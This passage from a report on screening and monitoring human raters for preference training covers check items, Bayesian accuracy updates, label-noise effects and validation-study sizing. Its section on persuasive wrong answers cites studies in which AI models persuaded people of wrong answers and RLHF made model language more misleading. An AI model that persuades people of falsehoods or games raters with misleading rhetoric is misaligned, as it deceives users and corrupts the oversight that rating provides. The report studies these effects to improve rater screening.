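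A company with money for 15,000 labels could also label 15,000 pairs once instead of 5,000 pairs three times. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how panels of annotators will label emotions, found that spreading a fixed budget across more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget levels. The gain from a second extra label on an item was less than half the gain from the first. Stiennon's team also chose more items over repeated labels for its training data. Repeated labels make more sense for answer keys and for data that will evaluate a model, because a wrong key causes every rater tested on that item to be scored incorrectly.

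### Updating the estimate of a rater's accuracy

A rater's entry score should be open to revision. A company can treat it as the first few results in a running estimate of the rater's accuracy and add the result of each check item as it comes in. The usual tool is a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a percentage with two numbers that act like counts of right and wrong answers.

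The starting counts come from the applicant pool. For a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 6 points, they are 38.3 right and 12.8 wrong. Before a rater answers anything, the company therefore knows about as much about her as if it had seen 51 answers. After that, it follows these steps:

1. Add the entry test's right and wrong answers to the counts.
2. Add the results of later check items in the same way.
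3. Divide the right count by the total to estimate her accuracy.
4. Use the beta distribution to find the chance that her true accuracy is below an acceptable level, here 75%.

For the hypothetical rater who scored nine out of ten, the counts become 47.3 and 13.8, which again gives an expected accuracy of 77.5%. If she then gets 25 of her first 40 check items right, the counts rise to 72.3 and 28.8, and the estimate falls to 71.5%. The chance that her true accuracy is below 75% is then about 78%.

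A company could reasonably retrain a rater when the chance that her accuracy is below 75% passes 75%, and stop giving her work when that chance passes 95%. Under this rule, this rater needs retraining. Her old results describe her less well after retraining, so the company could halve both counts before adding new ones. If she then gets 33 of the next 40 right, her estimated accuracy rises to 76.4% and she keeps working. If she gets 24 right, it falls to 66.4%, the chance that she is below 75% reaches 96%, and the company stops giving her work.

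The rule is cautious to avoid retraining good raters. A rater who is right 78% of the time would get 25 or fewer of 40 right in only about 2% of rounds. But the rule also misses many weak raters, since someone who is right 65% of the time would score that low in only 43% of rounds. A stricter threshold would catch more weak raters but also dismiss more good ones, so the right balance depends on how expensive it is to replace someone.

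These counts give a mistake from January the same weight as one from March. If raters drift, the company should shrink old counts a little each month. It can also check separately for short periods of poor labeling. Jung and colleagues let their model reject a prediction when it was too uncertain, which improves accuracy but covers fewer labels. A company could similarly send doubtful labels to a second rater.

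### Building the test and the check items

Attali argues that because certification tests tend to be unreliable, companies should develop and analyse them as carefully as other high-stakes tests. For preference raters, the company should start by drawing pairs at random from the real task, then remove only those that no fact or guideline can settle.

The company also needs to know how hard each pair is, which it can measure by giving new pairs to current raters whose accuracy it already knows. Suppose strong raters get one pair right 95% of the time and weak raters 90%, while on another pair they score 80% and 60%. If we divide the squared gap between the groups by the average variance of an answer, the harder pair distinguishes the two groups better than five of the easier ones. Knowing the difficulties also lets the company build several equally hard versions of the test, so that the same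 pass mark means the same thing in each.

The test needs fresh pairs because the answers to old ones can leak. Bragg and colleagues cite crowdworkers who identified check items and wrote programs that answered those items correctly and guessed at random on the rest. If new applicants suddenly do much better on only one old pair, the company should retire it. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred check items, since workers can learn a smaller set more easily.

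The company should score factual errors and guideline use separately. Two applicants may each get 40 of 50 pairs right, though one misses false claims and the other misreads the rules. They need different training, and perhaps different work. But in the example pool, a score based on 25 pairs has a reliability of only about 0.33, so the separate scores are better for deciding what to teach applicants than for rejecting them.

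A test can also teach applicants by showing them the right answer after each item, as the 20-essay test for novices did in *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016). A company can then pay for training and testing in one session, but it can't reuse those items as hidden checks.

### Persuasive wrong answers

As models improve, their mistakes get harder to see, so a test for raters should include wrong answers that a strong model has defended well. Recent experiments suggest that many people accept such answers.

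In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. For some people the assistant always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the accurate one (38%).

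Preference raters usually work without feedback, so they may never learn that a fluent model is unreliable on some topic. The experiment differs from their job in ways that probably exaggerate this danger. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard, and an AI that argues back is more persuasive than one that only states its answer. Raters can also look things up, which the participants were told not to do. Still, a company could reduce the problem by showing raters the correct answers to retired check items.

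The form of an explanation also affects how much people trust wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They accepted more answers, many of them wrong, when they also saw the model's reasoning or an argument for the answer. Showing arguments both for and against each answer produced the least false trust. A company that gives raters AI help could therefore have the AI argue against each response as well as for it.

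People can still help with cases where an AI is less confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked facts in such cases significantly more accurately than the AI did. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but the principle of sending these cases to people should hold up better than the specific result.

If raters miss persuasive errors, training on their labels can make those errors more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while making the model's language more misleading. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. An average accuracy score may hide this weakness in raters, since a rater can do well on ordinary pairs and still miss most persuasive errors. The company should therefore track accuracy separately on pairs that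 contain persuasive errors, and write new pairs of this kind for each generation of models.

### What better labels are worth

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the standard reference on the harm done by label errors. The researchers trained small models to summarise posts and hold conversations. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, which let them set the share of wrong labels exactly. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

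When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%. In the example pool, a 100-pair test would reduce the error rate from 25% to about 19%, which, based on these results, would add less than six points to the win rate. On hard pairs that raters mislabel 45% of the time, an improvement of the same size could add 11 to 17 points. A company would therefore gain more by assigning its best raters to its hardest pairs.

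Gao and colleagues found that errors did similar harm whether they fell at random or mostly on close calls. Errors on close calls looked much worse in Wu's results, which may be because Wu put every error among the closest pairs and studied the reward model.

Work from 2025 shows gains of varying size on real labels. *RLTHF* reversed the human labels that a reward model disagreed with, which were about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and a fifth in a summarisation dataset. The trained model's win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% in the first case but only from 59.4% to 60.2% in the second. Some of the reversed labels were surely already correct, so perfect correction might have helped more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people verified only a couple of percent of its training pairs, yet this work accounted for most of the improvement.

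Better training methods can replace some screening. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a method designed to tolerate errors did better than the ordinary one as errors increased, but worse when the labels were clean. Pan and colleagues got better results than earlier methods by using the reward model to filter out labels that didn't fit.

Their error detector flagged 39% of labels in Anthropic's dataset, for which the researchers had lightly vetted workers based on their writing. It flagged only 1.4% in a dataset from the Peking University project, whose earlier work had used a 90% pass mark and checked every batch. We would expect a gap in this direction if careful screening and checking worked. But the Peking University labels came partly from AI, and safety is often easier to judge than helpfulness, so screening may explain little of the gap.

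Screening raters can't produce good labels for a task that people are unable to judge. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time in two robotics datasets, which is worse than guessing. If a company sees similar results in a trial, it should change what it shows raters before it looks for better raters.

### The validation study

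To learn whether an entry test predicts later accuracy, a company would need to hire people regardless of their scores. It would give every applicant a 50-pair test and admit a random sample. It would hide the scores from managers, who might otherwise give high scorers easier work or more help. Scoring the first ten pairs separately would show how well a ten-pair test would have predicted accuracy.

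The company would measure each rater's accuracy after one week, one month and six months, each time on 50 pairs not marked as tests. Every pair would need a fact or guideline that settles it and an answer key from several experts. If raters share pairs, experts would judge only a few hundred in all, instead of 50 for each rater at each date. Using several equally hard sets would limit leaks. The company should also keep the results of raters who leave or lose the job, with the date and reason.

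The number of raters depends on the correlation the study has to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation r, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3,

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function on most calculators. Suppose the ten-pair test has a validity of 0.20. Fifty pairs measure later accuracy with a reliability of about 0.49, so the correlation in the data would be only 0.14. The study would need about 395 raters at six months.

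Showing that validity decays takes more raters, because the study must compare two uncertain correlations. If the 50-pair test's validity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 by the sixth month, about 450 raters would be enough, assuming that their measured accuracy at the two dates correlates at 0.4. The same comparison for the ten-pair test would take about 1,900. If 40% of raters leave within six months, the company would have to admit 750 to finish with 450.

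That is a large study for one company but a small share of the workforce of a big labelling platform. The main drawback is that the company forgoes the benefit of screening. Compared with hiring by the ten-pair test, it should expect at most about 140 extra mistakes in each rater's 5,000 labels. It could limit the harm by having a second person label the most important pairs. Several smaller platforms could run the same protocol and pool their results, which would show whether a test that works for one group of applicants works for another.
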